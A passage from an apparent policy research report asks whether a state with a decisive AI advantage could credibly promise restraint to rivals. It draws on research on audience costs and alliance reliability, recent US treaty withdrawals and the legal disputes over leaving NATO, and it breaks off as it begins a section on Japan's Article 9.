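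Voters who did learn of the breach would punish it only if they cared about a promise made to a rival. Hoffman, Agnew and colleagues argue in *Satisfaction, Alternatives, Investments and the Microfoundations of Audience Costs* that people punish broken foreign promises only when they feel committed to the relationship. They use the UN and NATO as cases, and Americans are unlikely to feel as attached to an adversary. Patell and Guest also doubt that voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

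Voters might care about the country's credibility instead. Levy and colleagues found that backing in raised by more than 30 percentage points the share of people who thought other countries would disbelieve future US promises, about as much as backing out did. But backing in lowered approval only about half as much as backing out. People evidently saw the damage to credibility in both cases but were more willing to accept it when the leader backed in. They might accept it even more readily if they thought AI had made other countries' trust less important.

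Survey respondents weren't told whether the intervention succeeded, and the president was helping a country under attack, which many people would consider a good reason to use force. Voters might blame a president much more for disabling a rival's defenses with AI. But they might also see it as a bloodless victory, and the president could describe it as self-defense.

The president who breaks the promise may also not be the one who made it. In 2003 Muammar al-Gadhafi of Libya gave up his nuclear program after seeking assurances that the United States wouldn't pursue regime change. Cebul and colleagues say that Washington arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011. By then Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush, and Obama won re-election the following year. One election is weak evidence, since voters had many other things to think about. But the experiments on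 backing in all test leaders who break their own word, and voters are unlikely to be stricter with a president who breaks someone else's.

Finally, voters need a way to act on their anger. A first-term president who lost 10 points of approval could well lose a close election. A second-term president can't run again, so voters can punish only the president's party, and if the president broke the promise soon after the inauguration, they would have to wait almost two years for the next congressional elections. Congress could remove the president sooner, but only if a majority of the House voted to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate voted to convict. In an evenly divided Senate, many senators from the president's own party would have to vote for conviction.

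## Do democracies keep their international promises more often?

If elections, courts and legislatures make promises harder to break, democracies should have a better record of keeping them. Most statistical studies find that they do. But the result depends on what researchers count as a broken promise, and some of the difference arises because democracies promise less. Nearly all the evidence comes from military alliances, since states have signed hundreds of them and it's usually clear who joined a war.

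### How long alliances last

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. Many writers had expected democracies to be poor partners, because public opinion shifts and voters keep replacing their leaders. An American promise to China would pair a democracy with a non-democracy, and alliances of that kind didn't share the advantage.

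Bennett's *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816–1984* (1997) also found that domestic politics affected how long alliances lasted, and that alliances became more likely to dissolve as they aged. So a promise doesn't seem to become more reliable just because it has lasted.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether countries left two-party alliances before the scheduled end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. They looked at leaders who came to power between 1919 and 2001. These changes in support were associated with early exits in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

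This is probably the most encouraging result for an American promise, because one of Patell and Guest's two worries was that elections would bring in people with different intentions. But it covers only whether a treaty is formally ended. Most alliances are easy to keep in peacetime, and a new government can leave one in force and still ignore it when a war comes.

### Who joins the war

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, used detailed data on alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states honored about 75% of them when war came. In 1980, Alan Sabrosky had put the figure at about 27%, but he had not checked closely whether each treaty covered the war in question.

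Leeds reasoned that forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so states mostly form the ones they mean to honor. Violations should then occur when a state loses little by breaking its word, or when circumstances have changed since the signing. The data fit both ideas. Non-democracies broke their commitments more often than democracies, and major powers more often than minor ones. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy also strongly predicted a broken promise.

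These findings are mixed evidence on whether an AI leader would keep its promises. The United States is a democracy, but it's also a major power, and a large AI advantage would be the kind of change in power that often preceded violations.

The 75% figure may also be out of date. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found that states honored 66% of their commitments before 1945 but only 22% afterwards.

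Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that long-lived alliances might only show that democracies gain more from putting a commitment in writing, so they measured whether members of a defense pact joined their allies' wars rather than how long the pact lasted. By this measure, democracies were less reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch also argue that democracies have two weaknesses as partners. Following foreign policy takes effort, which gives organized interest groups an advantage over ordinary voters, and each change of government changes who benefits from policy.

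Much of the disagreement comes from the measure. As Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, point out, the main test in Gartzke and Gleditsch's article counts any war an ally fought, whether or not the treaty required help. Leeds dropped wars that the treaty didn't cover. A hypothetical pair of states shows how the two methods can rank the same behavior in opposite ways:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
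|---|---|---|
| Wars its allies fought | 10 | 10 |
| Wars its treaties required it to join | 5 | 8 |
| Wars it joined, all of them required | 4 | 5 |
| Share of its promises it kept | 80% | 63% |
| Share of its allies' wars it joined | 40% | 50% |

Gartzke and Gleditsch also tested an unfinished update of the treaty data and found that democracies did violate their alliances more often. According to Chiba and colleagues, that result disappears when the same data are analyzed with Leeds's method. Leeds is one of the three, so they aren't neutral, but their objection about treaty terms is sound. An unpublished paper that Leeds wrote with another researcher found no significant relationship between democracy and violation once it accounted for other causes.

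A rival should probably care about both measures. Leeds's method measures whether a state does what it agreed to. But a state could keep an AI promise perfectly and still coerce other countries in every way the text doesn't cover, and it wouldn't matter much to those countries whether the coercion broke the promise.

### Promises that nobody tests

A record of kept promises is also weaker evidence of reliability if the promises were never tested. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, think this is why democracies look more reliable. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where allies rarely need military help. Peace may also help produce democracy, because a state without threatening neighbors has less need to build up its army and concentrate power.

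Suppose that all states abandon one in five of their alliances that face a serious threat, and none of the rest. If 10 out of 100 democratic alliances and 50 out of 100 others face such a threat, democracies will break 2 and other states will break 10. Democracies will look more reliable because they break a fifth as many alliances, even though all states respond to threats in the same way.

Nieman and Gibler modeled regime type and the level of threat together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. Reliability depended on the level of threat, and democracies were no more reliable than other states once the model accounted for threat. In an earlier version, *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (2019), they found that alliances meant to deter an attack were especially unreliable, and that the reliable ones were mostly in places where nobody was likely to invoke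 them.

*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a 2023 blog post, uses France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938 as its historical example. Both countries were democracies at the time. The post advises NATO's more exposed members to ask for troops, training and weapons instead of relying on a written commitment.

These data record how alliances ended, so they don't directly overturn Leeds's finding about wartime. But they make it risky to assume that democracies' record would hold for AI, because a promise of restraint would be hardest to keep when the leader could gain most from breaking it.

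### How democracies limit what they promise

The institutions that punish leaders for breaking promises also give them a reason not to make promises. Chiba and colleagues tested this on 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 by checking whether democracies were more likely to sign consultation pacts, in which allies agree only to confer in a crisis. One such pact, the 1912 agreement between Britain and France, let their military staffs plan together but made clear that neither country would break it by staying out of a war.

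With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance that an alliance required only consultation was 20% if none of its founding members were democracies, 35% if half were, and 55% if all were.

Democracies also wrote narrower defense pacts. Of the 260 pacts in the data, 45% limited the duty to fight to particular enemies, places or circumstances. In SEATO, the Southeast Asian defense treaty, for instance, the United States promised to fight only against "communist aggression", so it had no duty to help Pakistan in a war with India. After allowing for other factors, the odds of such limits were about 2.7 times as high in pacts with only democracies as in pacts with no democracies. This estimate is less certain than the one for consultation, because few defense pacts had only democratic members.

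Chiba and colleagues argue that even when a leader will soon leave office, a government has reason to be cautious about promises that come due later, because ratification involves a whole coalition of ambitious politicians, many of whom hope to govern by then. Some other scholars expect leaders who fear losing power to make strong commitments instead, so as to bind their opponents. Both motives probably exist, but caution seems to be the stronger one in the alliance data.

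Members of Congress who expected courts and voters to enforce an AI law would have the same reason to define coercion narrowly and exempt emergencies. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss found in 2011 that democracies use their right to suspend parts of human rights treaties more often than other states do. A country that uses this right hasn't broken the treaty.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point more generally in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. High rates of compliance may mean only that most agreements are shallow. Each side has more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so deterring cheating takes a stronger punishment.

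A promise of AI restraint could begin shallow and become deep even if its wording stayed the same. While the leading state lacks the means to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, it gives up almost nothing by keeping the promise. It gives up more as its advantage grows. Ten years of early compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the state would keep the promise once it had more to give up.

### Do agreements change behavior at all?

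Even a deep promise can have a good compliance record simply because the only states that sign it already plan to comply. This selection effect can make it look as if the promise caused the compliance. Political scientists debated the effect in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and IMF members could largely choose when to accept it.

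Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict current-account payments, which she attributed to concern for their reputations. States with a strong rule of law complied more, but, unexpectedly, democracies complied less than other states. Voters and courts may therefore affect whether a state keeps its promises in different ways, even though people often group them together as democratic institutions.

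Jana von Stein (2005) objected that the governments that accepted the article already differed from those that didn't. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments already intend to keep payments free. Forty of these accept the article, as do 10 of the other 50. If acceptance changes nobody's behavior, 80% of the governments that accepted will comply, compared with 20% of those that didn't. A researcher who ignored their intentions would attribute a gain of 60 percentage points to the article.

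Intentions are hard to observe, so von Stein used a statistical model that tried to allow for hidden reasons for signing. Most of the apparent effect of the commitment then disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) replied that the model relied on strong assumptions. They compared governments that accepted the commitment with similar ones that hadn't, and found that selection explained little of the difference. They also argued that a treaty can both attract states that mean to comply and hold them to it later.

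Chiba and colleagues think the two effects are connected, because a state that expects to be held to its word will choose its promises more carefully. The states under the strongest constraint will therefore seldom need to be held to their promises, and researchers will rarely see the constraint working. Human rights treaties show a similar pattern. The United States has been reluctant to sign some agreements that its policies already satisfy, while other governments sign readily and then flagrantly violate them.

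If a cautious democracy makes a broad promise with few exceptions, a foreign government can infer that the democracy probably expects to keep it. But this inference is only about what the state intends when it signs. A rival also needs to know whether the promise would still constrain the state if those intentions changed, and this constraining effect is the hardest for researchers to isolate.

### From helping friends to sparing rivals

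Democracies could find promises of restraint easier to keep than alliances. An alliance requires a state to make sacrifices for a friend, while a promise of restraint requires it to pass up a gain that would hurt a rival. Publics often dislike war, which tempts a democracy to abandon its ally but should make it easier to leave a rival alone. This advantage would shrink if AI allowed a president to coerce another country without sending soldiers.

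Other reasons for keeping an alliance don't apply to a promise made to a rival. Chiba and colleagues list several consequences of breaking an alliance, including losing the ally's help in other conflicts, losing the trade or aid that came with the alliance, and having difficulty finding new allies. A rival gives the leader little help to lose, and a dominant state might not need new allies.

Nonaggression pacts are a closer match, but Chiba and colleagues leave out treaties that promise only nonaggression, because such treaties resemble conflict management more than alliances. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that, when war put promises to the test, states honored 37% of nonaggression promises, 41% of defense pacts and 78% of neutrality promises. These figures leave out pacts under which peace held, but they provide no evidence that states find it easier to keep a promise not to attack than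 a promise to help.

The laws of war offer evidence about whether democracies keep their promises to enemies. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006) studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions were no less likely to kill civilians on purpose. The same was true of democracies that had signed. The killing depended instead on whether leaders thought it would help them win.

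James Morrow (2007) looked at a wider range of rules in twentieth-century wars and was more positive. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than those that hadn't, while ratification alone made little difference to other states. But compliance also depended heavily on reciprocity, with each side restraining itself partly because the other did. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to fear retaliation in kind.

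Arms control would be an even better comparison, but its most important cases are hard to use. The main nuclear treaties of the Cold War were between one democracy and one dictatorship, so a difference in their compliance could reflect many things besides regime type. More states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that ratifying it made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, after allowing for selection. That is evidence that security treaties can constrain states, but it doesn't show that democracies keep them better. And most of the treaty's members promised not to acquire a weapon they didn't have, whereas an AI leader would be promising not to use an advantage it already held.

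If a rival did accept Leeds's 75% as the chance that a promise would hold, it could still be too low for peace. In the earlier bargaining example, the weakening state would accept peace if it could be sure of getting 40 later. If it expects only 10 when the promise is broken, the rising state has to offer more as trust falls:

| Chance that the promise holds | Amount the rising state must promise | Rising state's total if it keeps the promise | Its gain from breaking the promise |
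|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 160 | 30 |
| 75% | 50 | 150 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 130 | 60 |

War would give the rising state 150. At 75%, a rising state that meant to keep its word would gain nothing from avoiding war, and below that it would do worse than if the other side attacked. The offer would then appeal only to a state that planned to break it. The threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but the problem is general. Promising more can make up for some distrust, but it also makes the promise more tempting to break.

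## Why has the United States been able to leave so many agreements since 2002?

A state that no longer wants to keep a promise can leave the agreement that contains it instead of breaking the promise. American presidents have done this repeatedly since 2002, usually without asking Congress, and no lawsuit has kept the United States in a treaty. The table covers the main cases, including four arms control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of land-based missiles, Open Skies allows unarmed observation flights, and New START capped long-range nuclear weapons.

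| Agreement | US legal form | How it ended | Stated reason | Reversed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | Notice December 2001, out June 2002 | Need for defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, not legally binding | President announced exit and restored sanctions, May 2018 | Limits too weak and temporary | No, talks on a return failed |
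| INF Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | Notice February 2019, out August 2019 | Russian missile that Washington said broke the treaty | No |
| Paris climate agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | Notice November 2019, out November 2020 | Economic cost | Yes, back in February 2021 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | Notice May 2020, out November 2020 | Alleged Russian breaches | No |
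| World Health Organization (WHO), first exit | Membership authorized by Congress | Notice July 2020 | Handling of COVID-19, Chinese influence | Yes, in January 2021, before it took effect |
| WHO, second exit | As above | Notice January 2025; complete in January 2026, according to Washington | Handling of COVID-19, unfair dues | Not so far |
| Paris, second exit | As above | Notice January 2025, out January 2026 | Economic cost | Not so far |
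| 66 organizations | Mixed | Presidential memorandum, January 7, 2026 | Contrary to US interests | Not so far |
| UN climate convention (one of the 66) | Treaty with Senate consent | Notice February 2026, out February 2027 | Contrary to US interests | Not so far |
| New START | Treaty with Senate consent | Expired February 5, 2026 | None needed | No replacement |

Later presidents have reversed only two of these exits. Joe Biden reversed both in 2021, and neither involved arms control. He signed the papers to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and American membership resumed 30 days later. A president can't revive an arms control treaty alone, because the other side must also agree, and by then both sides may have started building what the treaty banned.

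The January memorandum was less drastic than its total of 66 bodies suggests. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee, and 31 inside it. For the UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part or pay, as far as the law permits. But the list also includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons exports and imports. Leaving the climate convention required a separate formal notice, which the United Nations recorded on February 27 (*United States of America*, 2026), so the United States remains a party until February 27, 2027.

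### A treaty that ran out

New START expired without either country withdrawing. The United States and Russia had used the single five-year extension it allowed. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. Days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without any talks. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and the Russian newspaper's source said Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

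Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls such a dialogue useful but far too little, since their countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. The association also confirms that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that negotiations still hadn't begun by December.

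A law against withdrawal would have made no difference here. Only a domestic law containing the limits themselves could have kept them in force. A promise of AI restraint with an end date would have the same problem, because renewing it would require the support of whoever was president at the time.

### Joining takes the Senate, leaving takes one person

Although the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, it contains nothing about how to leave one.

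In the nineteenth century, the president and Congress usually shared the decision to leave a treaty. When Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory in 1846, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American ambassador that the president had a duty to conform. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how this changed. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and in 1927 the Coolidge administration left an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico. Over the rest of the twentieth century, presidents increasingly acted alone, and Congress rarely objected.

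Most legal scholars now accept the practice. Section 313 of the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, recognizes the president's authority to withdraw from a treaty when international law permits it. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* adds the condition that neither the Senate's original resolution nor a statute has limited withdrawal. The notes to section 313 leave open whether Congress could impose such a limit against a president's wishes.

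Presidents can withdraw from agreements on their own largely because Congress has let them. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disputes that this is enough and argues for a "mirror" rule, under which leaving an agreement would take a similar level of approval to joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find the theory compelling but note that courts haven't adopted it.

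When one person controls exit, returning can also be easier. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention is still valid, so a new president could rejoin both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. But knowing that the United States might return four years later would do little to reassure a rival that fears for its survival.

### Why the courts stayed out

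In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial judge ruled that Carter couldn't end the treaty alone, but an appeals court disagreed. In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter* without deciding who was right.

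Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought the case raised a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. They reasoned that judges had no standard to apply, because the Constitution has no rule on ending treaties and different treaties might call for different procedures.

Justice Lewis Powell also voted to dismiss, but only because Congress hadn't formally opposed Carter. He wrote that if it had, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the issue.

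When 31 members of Congress sued over the ABM Treaty, a trial court also dismissed their case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. *Goldwater* therefore gives presidents less legal support than their long run of successful exits might suggest. Experts at a July 2026 session, summarized in Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal*, pointed out that the justices decided *Goldwater* without oral argument and that no statute restricted Carter's withdrawal.

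### The Open Skies law that the executive ignored

Congress did pass such a statute in 2019. The House had proposed barring the Defense Department, with some exceptions, from spending money on leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide to leave, and Congress settled for a milder rule. At least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, the secretaries of state and defense had to tell Congress that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other members.

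Trump signed the law in December 2019 but said he would follow such provisions only where feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers. On May 22, 2020, the secretaries informed Congress and immediately sent the formal notice.

The 120 days mattered because of the election that November. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the exit took effect on November 22, 2020. If the Trump administration had waited, it could not have given notice before September 19, and the United States would have remained a member until March 19, 2021. Biden would have had two months to cancel the notice. He had criticized the exit as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russian breaches. Canceling a notice is much easier than rejoining a treaty, so the delay might have changed the outcome.

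Before the notice went out, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the waiting period was unconstitutional. The rest of the executive branch treats the office's legal advice as binding. Its *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), issued in September, argues that the president alone speaks for the country abroad and carries out its treaties, and that using a treaty's exit clause is part of carrying it out. On this view, Congress can't even delay the president's decision. The opinion relies heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president may decide which foreign states to recognize.

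The argument looks weaker outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that no court has found that the president has exclusive power over leaving treaties, and that the justices in *Zivotofsky* declined to endorse a broader exclusive power over diplomacy. It also questions whether making a president wait to send a message is the same as making the president contradict it. But the Office of Legal Counsel didn't release its full opinion until December 2020, after the exit was final.

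Congress did little in response. According to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused the administration of breaking the law, while the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the exit. Both chambers had passed the notice rule only months earlier, but they didn't act together to defend it. For a foreign government, the most worrying part is probably that legislators may agree to a limit when they give up nothing by doing so and then divide along party lines when a president ignores it.

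The WHO exit followed a similar pattern. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full for that fiscal year. The notice period ended in January 2026 with dues unpaid. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the State Department refused to pay and that the WHO, which put the debt at $278 million, doesn't consider the withdrawal complete. Just Security puts the debt at $133 million or more.

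The other members of the World Health Organization have treated the United States as though it were still a member. In May 2026 they agreed to suspend its voting rights from May 2027 if it didn't pay, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported. Treating it as a member may make it easier for a later president to return, but it hasn't made the current one pay or take part.

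### Who could enforce the law on NATO?

Congress went further in 2023, when it passed Section 1250A of the defense act for 2024. The section forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars federal spending on an unauthorized exit and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. It appears to be the first American law that prohibits a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally.

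One of the law's two main sponsors was Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state. The law may face a test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) reported that Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO.

On paper, section 1250A is the stronger kind of rule, because the president needs consent before acting. But the Office of Legal Counsel hasn't withdrawn its Open Skies opinion, and by the same reasoning section 1250A is unconstitutional. If the president accepted that advice and gave notice of withdrawal, the law would stop the withdrawal only if someone could sue and win.

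The challengers would have a good argument. In *Youngstown*, a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when the president defies Congress. A president can then win only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. In 2012, in an earlier round of the *Zivotofsky* case, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, which makes it harder to dismiss a NATO case as a political question.

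Finding someone with standing, the right to bring the claim, would be harder.

| Possible claimant | What the claimant would lose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members of Congress | Their vote on leaving | Courts treat this as an injury to Congress as a whole |
| The House or the Senate | Its vote, or its control over spending | A majority of the chamber would have to authorize the suit |
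| A group of 34 senators | Their power to block an exit | They would have to argue that part of section 1250A is itself unconstitutional |
| Americans who work for NATO | Their jobs | There may be fewer than 100, and NATO could choose to keep them |
| Companies with NATO contracts | Business | Few want to sue the current administration |

Section 1250A allows exit by an ordinary act of Congress, which doesn't need two-thirds of the Senate. This is a problem for the 34 senators' theory that a third of the Senate should be able to block exit from a treaty because it can block entry.

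An early version of the law, passed by the Senate, would have created a way to authorize a suit on behalf of either chamber, but negotiators removed that language. Participants in the Brookings session said that Congress had to choose between dropping it and losing the whole provision. The claimants would also have to act quickly, because the treaty allows a member to leave one year after giving notice, and a court might consider a case premature before the notice and pointless after the year was up.

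The experts in that session preferred to ask a court to declare that the United States had not legally left NATO. The court could issue the declaration against the State Department officials who handle NATO's treaty papers, without giving orders to the president. The declaration would also give the other members a strong reason to keep treating the United States as a member, much as the WHO's members have done.

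The president could still refuse to do much for NATO. Even if a court blocked a formal withdrawal, the Congressional Research Service doubts that the court could compel a president to honor the promise of mutual defense. One participant in the session reported that allied governments worry less about a formal withdrawal than about Washington leaving posts empty, blocking decisions or preventing a European response to Russia.

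A law against leaving an AI treaty would have the same weakness. A president who wanted to coerce another state could stay in the treaty and ignore it, so the law would need to forbid the coercion itself.

Opinions differ on how a court case over leaving NATO would end. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, by a former lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that Trump could probably leave, mainly because the courts might never hear the case. If the Supreme Court did hear it, the lawyer thinks it far from certain that the Court would accept the executive's argument. Some members of Congress want a tighter law. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) describes a bill introduced in September 2026 that would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it. But executive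 lawyers could use the same argument to reject that law.

### Two courts that did require parliament's consent

Judges in other countries have been willing to decide such cases. After British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, ministers claimed that they could give formal notice of withdrawal under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the Crown's name without Parliament's approval. Gina Miller, an investment manager, challenged them, and in January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers needed an act of Parliament.

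The judges in *Miller* relied on a narrower point than the mirror principle, though some participants in the Brookings session saw the case as the clearest example of that principle. EU membership had given people in Britain rights they could enforce in British courts, and ministers can't take away rights granted by Parliament. The judges accepted that ministers can normally leave treaties on their own, because most treaties don't change domestic law. If Britain promised AI restraint only in a treaty, *Miller* would probably not stop ministers from leaving it. A promise that Parliament had also written into domestic law would be much safer.

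South Africa's case is closer to the American one. In October 2016 its government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, after a dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited the country. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties but, like the American one, has no rule on leaving them. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, sued. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that if parliament must approve joining a treaty, it must also approve leaving it, and must do so before the government gives notice. The court ordered the government to revoke the notice, which it did the next month.

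So the executive may need parliament's consent to leave a treaty even if the constitution has no rule on withdrawal. But governments can often get that consent easily. The British government got the act it needed in under two months, and the country left the EU in 2020. In South Africa, the governing party had a majority in parliament and could have tried again, but the government eventually dropped its plan to leave.

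### Were the exits broken promises?

A defender of the American record would point out that most of these exits were lawful, because the treaties allowed members to leave after giving notice and the United States gave it. Withdrawal is also common. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts more than 1,500 exits from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Open withdrawal also warns other countries, while secret cheating does not.

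The United States could also cite Russian conduct as a reason for leaving two of the arms control treaties. NATO allies supported its finding that Russia had deployed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. On Open Skies, the administration complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and had refused one over a military exercise in 2019. Russia denied breaking the treaty. Twelve European governments shared some of the American concerns but regretted the decision to leave and called the treaty "functioning and useful".

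This defense doesn't cover every case. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal after UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. In 2005 the United States withdrew from a protocol that let other countries sue it at the International Court of Justice over the treatment of their arrested citizens. The protocol had no exit clause, and the court had ruled against the United States the year before in a case brought by Mexico.

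The ABM Treaty is the most relevant precedent for AI because in it the United States promised to limit a capability that could have given it an advantage over a nuclear rival. President George W. Bush said he was leaving because the world had changed and the country needed defenses against other enemies. He didn't accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was much weaker, so the United States had less to fear from ending the arrangement. It kept its promise for 30 years and then withdrew legally, with six months' notice, and a promise on AI might end the same way.

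Notice may even be dangerous in that situation, because it would give a rival six months in which to consider preventive war.

Russia has little ground for complaint, because it has left agreements too. In 2007 it suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and in 2023 it left the treaty. It left Open Skies in 2021, after the United States did. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified. Russian law already has something like Koh's mirror rule, since ending a ratified treaty normally requires a federal law. But no deputy in the lower house voted against the president's position on the test ban treaty.

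### How other governments responded

Predictions of lost trust are easier to find than measurements of it. Nevitt and Patel argue that allies and adversaries can't rely on commitments that may disappear with each change of administration, but they offer no evidence of how foreign officials' beliefs have changed. Rivals can see the pattern. When the United States gave notice in September 2026 that it was leaving a European anti-corruption group, 凤凰网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news item, listed the earlier exits from UN bodies and the 66 organizations.

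Some governments seem to expect the United States to come back. A European health diplomat told Geneva Solutions that WHO members might prefer to leave the American position unsettled, hoping the country would return later, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s.

The clearest evidence comes from the Iran nuclear deal. In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left it in 2018. When Biden's officials tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran demanded a guarantee that a later president wouldn't leave again. The Americans replied that no president could give one.

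In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Congress should at least make a political statement of support for the agreement. Iran also wanted to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could quickly resume enriching uranium if the United States left a second time. This dispute was one of several reasons the talks failed.

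## What does Japan's Article 9 show about constitutional limits on military power?

Iran wanted an American promise that would outlast the president who made it. A constitution seems the best place for such a promise, since a new leader usually can't rewrite it alone. Japan is the longest modern test of a constitutional limit on force. Its constitution has banned war and armed forces since 1947, and Japan has never amended it. Yet Japan now has a powerful military, is acquiring missiles that can strike other countries, and allows itself in some cases to use force when only an ally has been attacked.

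In the first paragraph of Article 9, the Japanese people renounce war and "the threat or use of force as means of settling international disputes". The second paragraph bars Japan from ever maintaining "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Amending the constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of all members of each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then of a majority of voters in a referendum.

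It's debatable whether Japan bound itself. American occupation officials drafted the text, and Yamamoto (2017), in *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution*, argues that Japan's leaders accepted disarmament in order to keep the emperor. The Americans soon regretted the article. When their troops left Japan for the Korean War in 1950, General Douglas MacArthur ordered Japan to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. From then on, the article's main defenders were Japanese, especially the Socialist and Communist parties. They used a limit they hadn't written to bind the conservatives who governed almost continuously from 1955, much as Elster's mentor Seip would have expected.

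### How a ban on armed forces came to allow an army

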